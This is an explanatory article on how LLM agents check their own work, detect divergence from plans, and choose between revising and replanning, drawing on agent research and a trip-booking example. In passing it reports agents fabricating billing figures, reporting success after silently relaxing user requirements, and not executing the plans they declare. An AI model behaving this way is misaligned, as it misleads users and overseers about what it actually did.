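# Self-verification by LLM agents and the choice between revising a plan and replanning

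## Plans, checks and the possible responses to a problem

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on a task by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, filling in forms or making payments. Longer tasks need a plan, and plans can go wrong, so many agents check as they work whether their results are sound and whether the rest of the plan still leads to the goal. In this process, called self-verification, an agent checks its own actions, results or progress by rereading them or gathering new evidence. Depending on what it finds, the agent may carry on, change the part of the plan it is working on (revision), or ask for a new overall plan (replanning).

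### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it makes it an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model. The scaffold adds tools and services, such as a memory or access to a booking site. Together they run a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts this with a workflow, in which a programmer sets the sequence of model calls in advance. An agent directs its own steps, so it also has to notice when those steps stop working.

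A common version of the loop, ReAct, cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that it gives a single model four jobs: choosing the strategy, choosing each action, formatting that action so a tool will accept it, and judging whether the result is good enough. The checking step is the point in the loop where the agent makes this last judgement. In a plain ReAct agent, it isn't a separate component, because the same model comments on the result and picks the next action in the same prompt.

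A person can judge an agent's work well enough on short tasks. But approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes, and agents are attractive largely because nobody has to watch them. Without that supervision, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm, a concern that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises about agents in general. In long plans, early errors also compound over every later step, according to Reid and colleagues. Anthropic therefore advises that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call, to assess its progress.

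A less obvious reason is that an agent can't give up if it has no way to reject its own work. Afoud and Wu describe a ReAct loop that can no longer make progress but keeps going until it hits an outside limit on steps or cost. The caller then receives either nothing or a plausible answer, and can't tell from the answer whether the work behind it was any good.

### Global and local plans

Take an agent with the job of getting a researcher to a conference in another city. The conference opens at 9:00 on Thursday 11 March and ends on Friday afternoon, and the researcher would like to see a museum while there. The agent starts with a global plan, the overall division of the task into subtasks:

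1. Book a flight out on Wednesday morning.
2. Book a hotel for Wednesday and Thursday nights.
3. Book a museum visit for Wednesday at 15:00.
4. Book a train home on Friday evening.

Each subtask then gets a local plan, which lists the steps for carrying it out. For the flight, the steps might be to search for Wednesday departures, drop the ones over budget, pick the earliest arrival, enter the passenger's details, pay, and save the confirmation.

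The two levels make up for each other's weaknesses. According to *HiPlan* (2025), an agent that breaks the whole task down before acting has a clear direction, while one that plans step by step adapts quickly but tends to lose sight of the overall structure. A step-by-step agent might choose a cheap flight that lands on Thursday at noon, even if that arrival time defeats the purpose of the trip. With a global plan as well, the agent can change how it books the flight without losing track of that purpose.

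Constraints divide in a similar way. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu et al., 2025) separates a trip's local constraints, which concern only one aspect, such as the type of hotel room, from its global constraints, which span several, such as the total budget. (The paper uses "global plan" differently, to mean the finished itinerary after all the parts are merged.) An agent can swap one hotel for another of the same price without thinking about the train. If the new hotel costs twice as much, the train may no longer be affordable, and the agent won't notice unless it checks the shared budget as well as the hotel subtask.

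### Five responses, four incidents

At a checking step the agent has five responses open to it:

- *Continue* with the next step of the plan as written.
- *Retry* the same action.
- *Revise the local plan*: choose different steps for the current subtask and leave the global plan standing.
- *Request replanning*: ask for a new global plan for what remains of the task.
- *Stop and ask a person.*

Requesting replanning and asking a person are both forms of escalation, which means passing a problem to a person or to whatever can change the global plan. The component that carries out a subtask often has to request replanning because it cannot change how the task is divided into subtasks. *CoAct* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with this limit, and it states the choice between proceeding, revising and requesting a new global plan most directly.

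Now suppose that the airline's booking service times out. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool failures by two properties. A failure is explicit if it comes with an error that a program can read, and implicit if the response looks normal but its content is wrong. It is also either transient or permanent. A retry can clear a transient failure, but a permanent one requires another route to the same result, or a graceful stop if there is none. The timeout is explicit and most likely transient, so the agent should retry, and neither plan needs to change.

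After a timeout, the booking may have gone through even though no answer arrived, and a blind retry would then buy a second seat. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) states that recovery has to avoid repeating harmful effects as well as discarding valid work. So the agent should look up the researcher's existing reservations before retrying. If the tenth attempt also times out, the agent should stop treating the failure as transient and book through another site, which is already a small revision of the plan.

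Next, the airline cancels the flight after the agent has bought the ticket. A later flight that day lands at 13:30. This is a divergence, a state in which carrying out the rest of the plan as written would no longer achieve the goal. (The timeout was not a divergence, since the plan still worked once the service answered.) Only one subtask is affected, so the agent revises the local plan, books the later flight, and leaves the hotel, the museum and the train unchanged. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes an agent design that enforces this limit. When observations conflict with the plan, the agent may change only the active subtask's plan and working record, leaving finished or independent subtasks as they were. The paper calls this "node-local replanning", but it is a revision because the global plan does not change.

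The case would be much less clear-cut with a slightly different timetable. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* that, for travel agents of this kind, a replacement flight can shift the arrival time and rule out a planned visit. If the later flight lands at 16:00, for example, the researcher misses the museum slot. Whether such a change calls for replanning or only revision depends partly on how much detail the global plan contains. An entry such as "Museum, Wednesday at 15:00" has to change, but if the entry is "Museum, some time during the stay", the global plan can stand and the agent need only revise the local plan for the museum.

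Suppose instead that Wednesday's flights have all gone and the first one on Thursday lands at noon. No sequence of steps under "book a flight" will get the researcher to a 9:00 opening, and searching another airline site would waste time, so the agent has to request replanning. A new global plan might put the researcher on a night train on Wednesday, drop the first hotel night and move the museum to Friday afternoon. Only one of the four original subtasks, the train home, would stay the same.

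There may be no night train either. Yuan and colleagues include two relevant rules in their definition of the problem. First, an agent that finds no workable itinerary cannot conclude that none exists, because its search may have crashed or run out of budget. Second, the agent may not relax the user's requirements without saying so. An agent that books the Thursday flight and reports success breaks the second rule. Missing the opening session might be acceptable, but that is the researcher's decision, so the agent should stop and ask. Agents also stop when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic lists common reasons for its coding agent, Claude Code, to stop, including offering a choice between approaches, clarifying a vague request, getting missing access, and seeking approval before an action.

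In the last incident, the hotel's site confirms the room for Wednesday 17 March, a week too late, with a reservation number and an email. This is a silent fault, a wrong result that arrives in the normal format with no error message. Zhu and colleagues call it an implicit failure. The agent will continue as if the booking were correct unless the checking step compares the date on the confirmation with the date in the plan.

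If the agent does catch the error, changing the plan won't be enough, because the wrong booking already exists. The agent has to repair it. A repair removes an error from work the agent has already produced, whereas a revision changes the steps it will take. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* distinguishes internal states, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which require compensation. The agent can restore a draft itinerary from a saved copy, but for a non-refundable room it has to cancel, ask the hotel for a refund, and perhaps go back to the researcher about the loss.

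### The four outcomes of a check

Whether a booking is sound and whether the agent's check passes it are separate facts. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, who study agents that work through a computer's command line, cross the two and get four outcomes:

| | The check passes the work | The check reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is sound** | Correct pass | False alarm |
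| **The work is flawed** | False acceptance | Detected error |

Their term for a false acceptance is "missed error". On the trip, the agent makes a correct pass if it reads "10 March" on the hotel confirmation and moves on, and it detects an error if it reads "17 March" and stops. It makes a false acceptance if the date is wrong but it sees the word "confirmed" and looks no further. It might raise a false alarm by reading 10/03 as 3 October and cancelling a correct booking. This wastes time, and if the hotel has since sold out, the agent can't book the room again.

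Some checks end without a verdict because the check itself fails, times out, or gets cut off. Luo and colleagues class these as unresolved. If the reservation page doesn't load, the agent has learned nothing about the hotel and shouldn't count the check as a pass.

Two rates follow from the table, leaving unresolved checks aside. The detection rate is the share of flawed results that the check reports as flawed:

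detection rate = detected errors / (detected errors + false acceptances)

Pass reliability is the share of results passed by the check that are in fact correct:

pass reliability = correct passes / (correct passes + false acceptances)

Detection rate and pass reliability, the share of passed work that is sound, are easy to confuse but can differ widely. A check might catch 60% of flawed bookings and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. If 10 of 100 bookings are flawed, it passes 4 flawed bookings and 81 sound ones, so pass reliability is 81/85, or about 95%. If 60 of 100 are flawed, it passes 24 flawed bookings and 36 sound ones, so pass reliability drops to 60% even though the detection rate is unchanged. With the same check, a pass is therefore less reliable when the agent makes more mistakes.

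### Whether, where, and whether it helped

Detecting an error is only the first step in fixing it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, treats detecting an error, locating its cause and repairing the damage as separate abilities, any one of which can fail while the others work. *Agent System Operations* (2026) makes a similar division. Anomaly detection determines when to intervene, root cause localization narrows down what to repair, and resolution carries out the recovery.

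The hotel booking shows why it is useful to keep them separate. Suppose the agent booked the flight correctly but miscopied the arrival date into its notes as 17 March, then used the notes to book both the hotel and the museum. At the hotel's confirmation page, it notices that the date doesn't match the flight. Rebooking the hotel seems to fix the problem because it removes the mismatch on the screen, but the museum ticket is still for the following week, and the notes still hold the wrong date when the agent comes to book the train.

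Hu and colleagues call this "symptom patching". They define the root cause as the first uncorrected action that made the task impossible for the agent to complete, which here is the slip in the notes. In a similar case of theirs, an agent skipped the real billing records and made up the charges, and the false figures ended up in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post doesn't fix the memo or recover the true records. Finding the cause gets harder as the task goes on, because many such agents see only their most recent screenshots, which may no longer show the evidence of an early mistake even though its effects remain in the files.

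The choice between revising and replanning also depends on where the fault is. Afoud and Wu propose pairing each level of the plan with its own check, so that a rejection shows which level to redo. In the trip example, a check on single steps would catch the wrong week in the hotel form. A check on the assembled bookings would catch a flight that lands after the museum slot, even though each booking is correct on its own. The agent would then go back to how it divided the task into subtasks. A final check would compare the whole itinerary with what the researcher asked for.

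The response can still fail. The agent can find the mistake in its notes, book everything for the right week, and forget to cancel the room it no longer needs. The repair is new work and can contain new errors, so it needs a check too, with the same four possible outcomes. Some damage cannot be repaired. *Agent System Operations* notes that checking at intervals cannot help when a harmful action becomes irreversible before the next check. If a room is non-refundable, the agent should compare the dates before it pays.

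## How an agent tells that execution has diverged from its plan

An agent booking a trip will run into things its plan didn't mention. The airline may swap the aircraft, the hotel may ask for a deposit, or the museum may require a phone number. If the agent stopped for each of these, it would never finish booking the trip, so its checks have to pick out the few that keep the plan from working.

### What counts as a divergence

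Execution has diverged from a plan when carrying out the remaining steps as written, from the present state, would not reach the goal. The term applies only if the plan would have reached the goal from the state where it began. A step that the agent has tried without success still counts as a remaining step.

Under that last rule, a failed action such as the booking timeout is not in itself a divergence. Execution can also diverge from the plan when every action has succeeded, as it did when the airline cancelled the flight.

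Departures from a plan's written steps are often harmless. An agent that books the hotel before the flight departs from its planned order, but the bookings still produce the same trip.

A missed subgoal matters only if the goal depends on it and no later step makes up for it. Suppose the agent gives up on the museum's slow website and goes on to book the train. No later step buys a museum ticket, so this is a divergence. But if the conference badge turns out to include free entry, the researcher doesn't need a ticket and the rest of the plan still works.

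Some plans are wrong from the start. Suppose an agent is booking a researcher's trip to a conference, and its planner misreads the programme and schedules the train home for 15:00 on Friday, when the closing session runs until 17:00. All four bookings succeed and their confirmations match the plan, so an agent that only checks for divergence will miss the mistake. To find it, the agent has to compare the plan with what the researcher asked for.

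An agent can't always tell which of these situations it is in. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) distinguishes the external world from a robot's internal model of it. A divergence occurs in the world, but the agent has only its model. If the airline emails its cancellation notice to the researcher and not to the agent, execution has diverged from the plan, but the agent's records still show no problem.

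### Checking what the remaining steps need

In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program named STRIPS made its plans. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that the state after a step often differed from the state STRIPS had predicted. They also saw that the two didn't have to match exactly, because most facts about a room don't affect whether the plan succeeds, so the problem was to work out which facts do.

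STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can take it, and its effects, the facts it adds to or removes from the robot's model of the world. Before the robot can push box A to box B, it has to be next to A, A has to be pushable, and the two boxes have to be in the same room. The effect is that A is next to B.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, used these descriptions to calculate a "kernel" for each point in a plan: a set of facts that is enough, at that point, for the rest of the plan to work. The calculation runs backwards from the goal:

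kernel after the last step = the facts that make the goal true

kernel before step *i* = the preconditions of step *i*, plus every fact in the next kernel that step *i* does not itself add

The trip's four bookings give five kernels, if a "suitable" flight is one that lands on Wednesday in time for the museum:

| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| Before booking the flight | A suitable flight, a room, a museum slot and a train seat are available |
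| Before booking the hotel | The flight booking is valid; a room, a museum slot and a train seat are available |
| Before booking the museum | The flight and hotel bookings are valid; a museum slot and a train seat are available |
| Before booking the train | The flight, hotel and museum bookings are valid; a train seat is available |
| At the end | All four bookings are valid |

The aircraft type and the hotel's deposit appear nowhere in the table, so changes to them can't trigger an alarm.

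After every action, Fikes's monitoring program, PLANEX1, checks the kernels from the bottom of the table up, rather than testing only the kernel for the next step. If the final kernel holds, the task is done. Otherwise, the first true kernel it finds determines which step to carry out next, and if none is true, the robot needs a new plan. This search lets the robot skip a step whose effects already hold or repeat a step that failed.

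Suppose the airline cancels the flight just before the agent books the museum. Four of the five kernels need a valid flight, so only the first can still hold. If it does, the agent goes back to step one and books another flight. This makes the third kernel true, so the agent then books the museum without booking a second hotel room. But the first kernel also needs a free room. If the hotel has sold out since the agent booked, no kernel holds, and PLANEX1 calls STRIPS to make a new plan. It gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, so a one-step plan, "book another flight", is enough to return to the original plan. Fikes calls this replanning, but it is closer to a revision because the rest of the original plan stays the same.

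Fikes illustrates the method with a robot that has to push three boxes together while its model of the rooms is wrong. On the way to the first box, it bumps into another box that isn't in its model. The action has failed, but its preconditions still hold, so the robot adds the obstacle to its model and tries a different route. It then finds that the first box is already next to the second and skips that push. Finally, it finds a door closed that its model shows as open. No kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room, after which the robot resumes the original plan at its last step. The plan to use that door was wrong from the start, but PLANEX1 still detects the error because an open door is one of the preconditions.

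The method has limits that also matter for LLM agents. Fikes and Nilsson point out that the monitor treats every sensor reading from the robot as correct. It also doesn't look for more data when it can't tell whether a fact holds. It keeps the old plan whenever it can, on the assumption that replanning takes a lot of work, so it may miss a better plan.

LLM agents face a further difficulty because their plans rarely list preconditions and effects. Given a step such as "book a hotel", the agent has to work out which facts the later steps need and then find evidence for them.

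### What a check can rest on

Three methods from 2023 cover most of the options. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, using only its own judgement. In CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, the model consults a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter before it corrects itself. In Reflexion, the agent writes a note after each attempt on what went wrong and reads it before the next. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) reports that Reflexion typically keeps the last one to three notes and that it reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

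A lesson for the next attempt doesn't help a researcher who already has a non-refundable room booked for the wrong week. In much of the later work, the check therefore happens during the attempt. Some systems also set the criteria before the work starts, or use a separate judge instead of letting the model evaluate its own work.

The check that requires the least work is for the agent to reread its transcript, the record of what it has done and observed. Rereading can reveal a skipped step or a contradiction, such as a flight on 10 March and a hotel on 17 March, but not a cancellation that no tool has reported. Models also misread transcripts. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) describes a coding agent with an adviser, a second model that reviewed the transcript every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the exact location of the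 bug, but the adviser concluded that the agent had not found it yet and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a fix only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to stop.

A written assertion is harder to misread, since it states in advance a condition that must hold. AdaPlanner, another 2023 system, writes assertions into the plan itself. Lawton and colleagues attach a condition to every step, preferably one that a program can check without calling a model. One of their test questions is how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The step that looks up Kipchoge's pace must leave a value named "denominator" in the agent's memory. Testing for that value takes almost no compute and leaves no room for hallucination, but it shows only that the value exists. If the agent had looked up the speed of light by mistake, the step would still pass.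 Similarly, the condition "the hotel gave a reservation number" would pass for a room booked for the wrong week, but "the check-in date equals the arrival date" would catch the error.

The value of an assertion also depends on what the system does when the assertion fails. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) derives single-condition constraints from the task before execution and tests each step's output against the ones that apply to it. After a set number of failures, however, it falls back on a plain LLM response for that step so that the plan can finish. Later steps may then build on output that never passed its check.

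Coding agents can also write tests, short programs that run the new code and compare the result with an expected one. A test produces evidence that wasn't in the transcript, but the expected result comes from the agent and may be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) measures how often agents write correct tests. It counts a set of tests as correct if the tests for the reported bug reproduce it and pass once the official fix is in place, and the tests of existing behaviour always pass. When a model wrote the tests without extra guidance, only 12.97% of the sets were correct. With the paper's proposed system, average correctness ranged from 23.44% to 46.41%, rising with more iterations.

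Bad tests can accept wrong code and reject correct code. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the setup that caught the most wrong code changes caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. An agent relying on these tests would reject about half of its correct changes. If half of all its changes were correct, about 81% of those that passed would be correct.

An agent that trusts a faulty test may "fix" code that was never broken. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that agent-written tests can expose unusual cases, but tests with wrong expectations can misdirect the repair. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, found examples of this in an analysis of 21,120 runs by coding agents. The standard plan told each agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and validate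 the fix. In 31 cases across four models, an agent consistently solved a problem only when it had no such plan. With the plan, it wrote a faulty test for the bug and kept trying to satisfy it, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. The agent may have seen some of these solutions in training.

Querying the environment again can reveal changes that the agent did not cause. In the trip example, the agent would reopen the airline's reservation page and check the flight's status. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that pairs an action with a small function to test whether the expected effects occurred, and that replans if the action failed. If the agent checks only the effects of its latest action, it will confirm the hotel booking without noticing that the flight is gone. A kernel avoids this by including earlier results that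 later steps still need. Even a well-chosen query has the weakness that Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged, since the reservation page can be out of date.

*Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds anticipatory reflection, in which the agent chooses an action and, before taking it, asks what it should do instead if that choice is wrong. The agent stores the alternatives, acts, and then checks the states before and after the action against the subtask's aim. If the result doesn't fit, it goes back and tries an alternative, and it makes a new plan only when it runs out of them. In one example, the agent has to find the colour of a picture frame that the user bought in a given month. It opens one order, sees no frame, and returns to the list to open another.

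Wang and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Their agent succeeded on 23.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for a tree search that also tried alternatives and 19.8% for an agent that planned and acted without trying alternatives. The gain over tree search is small, but their agent also needed fewer new plans, 0.64 per task compared with 1.16. The approach only works when the agent can go back, as it can after opening a page of past orders but not after making a payment.

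Finally, a separate critic can review work it didn't produce. It still depends on the evidence it gets, and a critic that has to give advice may report problems that don't exist. Liu and colleagues give an example in their work on monitoring with SAGE, a system in which an adviser model studies a finished run and writes a new plan for the next. In one case, the first run had already solved the problem. Without that information, the adviser told the agent to work in a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a fix.

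LIVEPLAN uses fixed rules to decide when an agent needs advice. A program turns the transcript into a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, then checks for ten patterns, such as loops, long spells in one phase, or an attempt to submit code without validating it. Only when it finds a pattern does it call an adviser model, which it asks only for the next step. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% of problems by itself, 28.8% with an adviser every five steps, and 34.1% with LIVEPLAN. With two other models, LIVEPLAN beat the five-step adviser by 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points. Part of this lead may come from better timing, since LIVEPLAN changes when the advice arrives as well as how the agent's progress is judged.

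Liu and colleagues call these patterns "behavioral drift" and define this as a departure from common expectations, which is not the same as diverging from a plan. An agent that opens the same file four times may still have a plan that works. Another may search, fix and validate in the right order but submit the wrong fix, and no rule about the order of phases will catch that.

### Checks written before the work begins

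The agent that divides up a task has the best information about what each subtask is for. VERIMAP, the system presented in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore has the planner write the checks. For each subtask, the planner specifies the instructions, the named inputs and outputs, and verification functions, which are tests that the output must pass. Some of these tests are Python code, and others are plain-language instructions for a model to apply. The planner has no access to the benchmark's own tests.

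A weaker model then carries out each subtask without seeing the whole task. A verifier runs all the functions and rejects the output if any of them fails. The worker gets the error message or explanation and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If every attempt fails, the planner receives the record of what happened and writes a new plan, and execution starts again from the beginning. The system stops after at most five rounds.

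Xu and colleagues show how this works on an olympiad problem, which asks for a real number *x* that is never a solution of the following equation, whatever the value of *a*:

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction with the denominator *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4, which is zero when *x* is 2 or −2. The worker concluded that no *a* works for either number and gave both as answers. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero, and putting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every *a*. At *x* = 2 the left side is always 16, so no *a* works, and 2 is the only correct answer.

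A comparison system used a generic verifier that could judge the answer only by the subtask's instructions. It accepted the wrong answer because both numbers do make the denominator zero. VERIMAP's planner had written a Python function for the last step that substituted each candidate into the original equation. The function rejected −2 with an explanation, and the worker's next answer was correct. The function caught the error because it tested the answer against the original problem, while the generic verifier repeated the worker's reasoning.

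The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o mini as the worker, both old models by now. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each system got right:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 working alone | Planner with generic verifier | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several documents) | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
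| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VERIMAP came first on all five, although its lead over GPT-4.1 alone on the olympiad problems is negligible. Replanning accounts for much of the result. Without it, VERIMAP scored 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 32.0% on Olympiads. The system with the generic verifier gained nothing from replanning on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because its verifier rejected almost no answers. False acceptances there came to 71.6%, apparently as a share of all tasks. The system got the remaining 28.4% right, so the verifier seems to have accepted every wrong answer.

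VERIMAP cut false acceptances on that benchmark to 23.0%, but false alarms rose from zero to 21.6%. On HumanEval, false acceptances fell from 13.5% to 2.1%, while false alarms rose from 0.7% to 18.6%. The strict rule for combining checks is a likely cause of the added false alarms. The planner wrote about 14 Python functions per task for BigCodeBench-Hard. If each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a correct answer, about a quarter of correct answers would fail at least one.

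The type of check also matters. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all the functions were in plain language, VERIMAP had slightly more false acceptances than the generic verifier (21.2% against 18.8%). On Olympiads, it still accepted wrong answers in 55.4% of tasks, so the worked example shows it performing better than it often does.

With stronger planners, the results are mixed. When OpenAI's o3 did the planning, VERIMAP scored 68.4% on Olympiads, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone, but 89.0% on HumanEval, compared with 95.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VERIMAP trailed by about 20 points on MultiHopRAG. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does very well at a task, writing a good plan for another agent may be harder than solving the problem.

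### Declared plans and executed plans

All these checks compare the work with a plan or a goal. Whether the agent is carrying out the plan at all is a separate matter, which Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, examined in September 2026. They ran three models on four benchmarks under three conditions:

- In the first, the agent had no explicit plan and simply chose one action after another in a ReAct loop.
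- In the second, it wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of the same ReAct loop. Nothing forced the agent to follow it.
- In the third, the agent chose one of four kinds of plan, and a program built for that kind controlled the execution. The options were a fixed list of steps, a list that the agent updates after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals for separate workers, and a search that runs several candidate plans and picks the best result.

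For the second condition, a rule-based program compared each run with its plan. A run kept the plan's structure only if every step the program could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between. On three of the benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs kept the structure, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result, for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench.) Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

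These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, which suggests that it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. The percentages also don't measure how often execution diverged, because skipping a step counts against a run even when the step was unnecessary.

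The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4, as percentages of runs. The last two columns are for enforced plans. In one, the model chose the kind of plan for each task, and in the other, every task got the kind that turned out to work best on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kept declared structure, plan in prompt | Success, no plan | Success, plan in prompt | Success, enforced plan, model's choice | Success, enforced plan, best kind |
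|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, and on two benchmarks success was slightly lower than with no plan. Enforcing the plan helped a great deal on ALFWorld and less elsewhere. Some of the 91.8% comes from extra attempts, since the best kind of plan on ALFWorld was the search, which executes several plans per task. But when Oota and colleagues gave the plain ReAct agent three attempts and let the same judge choose among them, the search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The models were poor at choosing a kind of plan, doing no reliably better than random picks with the same overall frequencies.

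Success is weak evidence that an agent followed its plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 with a plan in its prompt succeeded in 48.0% of runs but kept its declared structure in only 27.4%, so at least 20.6% of runs, more than two in five of the successes, succeeded without keeping it. Gemma-4 kept the structure in 21.5% of runs but succeeded in only 15.3%, so some runs followed the plan and failed. A model's ratings of plan quality also had almost no correlation with success on ALFWorld (at most 0.18).

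An agent that departs from its plan can still succeed by reacting sensibly to what it sees, by luck, or by remembering a solution from training. In the coding runs that Liu and colleagues analysed for *From Plan to Action*, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs therefore followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. For two of the other models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely, yet its success rate dropped substantially when the plan was removed.

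A supervisor can't tell from a good result alone whether an agent followed its plan. Suppose a researcher approves a plan that includes comparing the cancellation terms of three hotels, and gets a pleasant room at a fair price. The agent may still have booked the first hotel it found. To find out whether it opened the other two hotels' pages, the researcher has to check the log of its actions.

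## How a verdict becomes a revision or a replanning request

After a check finds a problem, the agent has to choose a response. If the flight is gone, it could retry the booking, look for another flight, request a new global plan or ask the researcher. Designers use three kinds of rule for this choice, and most systems mix them. A model can judge which response fits, a program can respond whenever a fixed condition holds, or the agent can count failures and change its approach when the count passes a limit.

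An agent can also avoid the choice by replanning at every step. GoalAct, described in *Enhancing LLM-Based Agents via Global Planning and Hierarchical Execution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), rewrites its global plan before each step, using the user's request, the list of tools and the record of events so far. Each step in the plan names only a broad skill, such as searching, coding or writing, and the agent works out the details when it reaches that step.

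On a benchmark of 300 legal tasks, GoalAct's answers contained an average of 87% of the required key phrases, compared with 79% when Chen and colleagues removed the global plan. The difference measures the value of having a plan, not of rewriting it so often. Another method that could adjust its plan after each task scored 54%. On the conference trip, GoalAct would never have to decide whether a problem was big enough for a new plan, but it would reconsider the hotel, the museum and the train after every flight search, and each rewrite could change something that was fine.

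### Letting the model judge

CoAct has a model choose between revising a plan and replanning. A global planning agent divides the task into phases, each with a clear outcome, and hands them to a local execution agent. The local agent carries out a phase, collects results and error messages, and compares its actions with the global plan. It then decides whether to revise its own plan, request a new global plan or move on to the next phase. The planning agent reviews each request and decides whether to replan. The paper's pseudocode, however, has no branch for local revision, and a failed check leads straight to a replanning request.

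Hou and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a shopping task. A ReAct agent looks for the right product category, sorts the products by price and pages through them. If no category fits the request, the agent keeps looking for one while details of the search accumulate in its prompt. CoAct's local agent can instead ask the planning agent for a different approach.

CoAct's results are now mainly of historical interest. On 500 WebArena tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, average success was 9.4% for ReAct, 13.8% for CoAct, and 16.0% for CoAct with forced stopping, which ends the dialogue after a set number of exchanges. These figures don't measure how much the choice between revising and replanning helps, because CoAct also splits the work and the context between two agents. Hou and colleagues didn't test a version with both agents but without the choice.

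Forced stopping, though a crude rule, added 2.2 points, half the gain from replacing ReAct with CoAct. In one group of shopping tasks, Hou and colleagues traced about 60% of CoAct's failures to repeated actions that used up the allowed rounds, and about 40% to a poor global plan. In the repetitive runs, the local agent could have revised its plan or requested replanning, but it often seems to have done neither.

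Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), the design in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, gives the model more guidance. After every action, a Supervisor model marks the current subtask as completed, failed or in need of more steps. It also indicates whether the subtask's plan has to change. Its instructions are to keep changes to a minimum and ask for one only in these cases:

- Actions keep failing, or the environment contradicts the plan's assumptions.
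- An obstacle has come up that the plan can't handle.
- The plan turns out to lack an essential step.

A Planner model then reads the Supervisor's reason and can still keep the old plan. A revision therefore needs two judgements in its favour. This should prevent some needless changes, but either judgement could also block a necessary one.

TDP's global plan is a graph that links each subtask to the ones that need its results. The Supervisor changes the graph only between batches, when all the subtasks that were ready to run have finished. It may reword unfinished subtasks, add new ones, or remove those that have become unnecessary or impossible. The paper's name for this is "self-revision", but it is a form of replanning because it changes the global plan.

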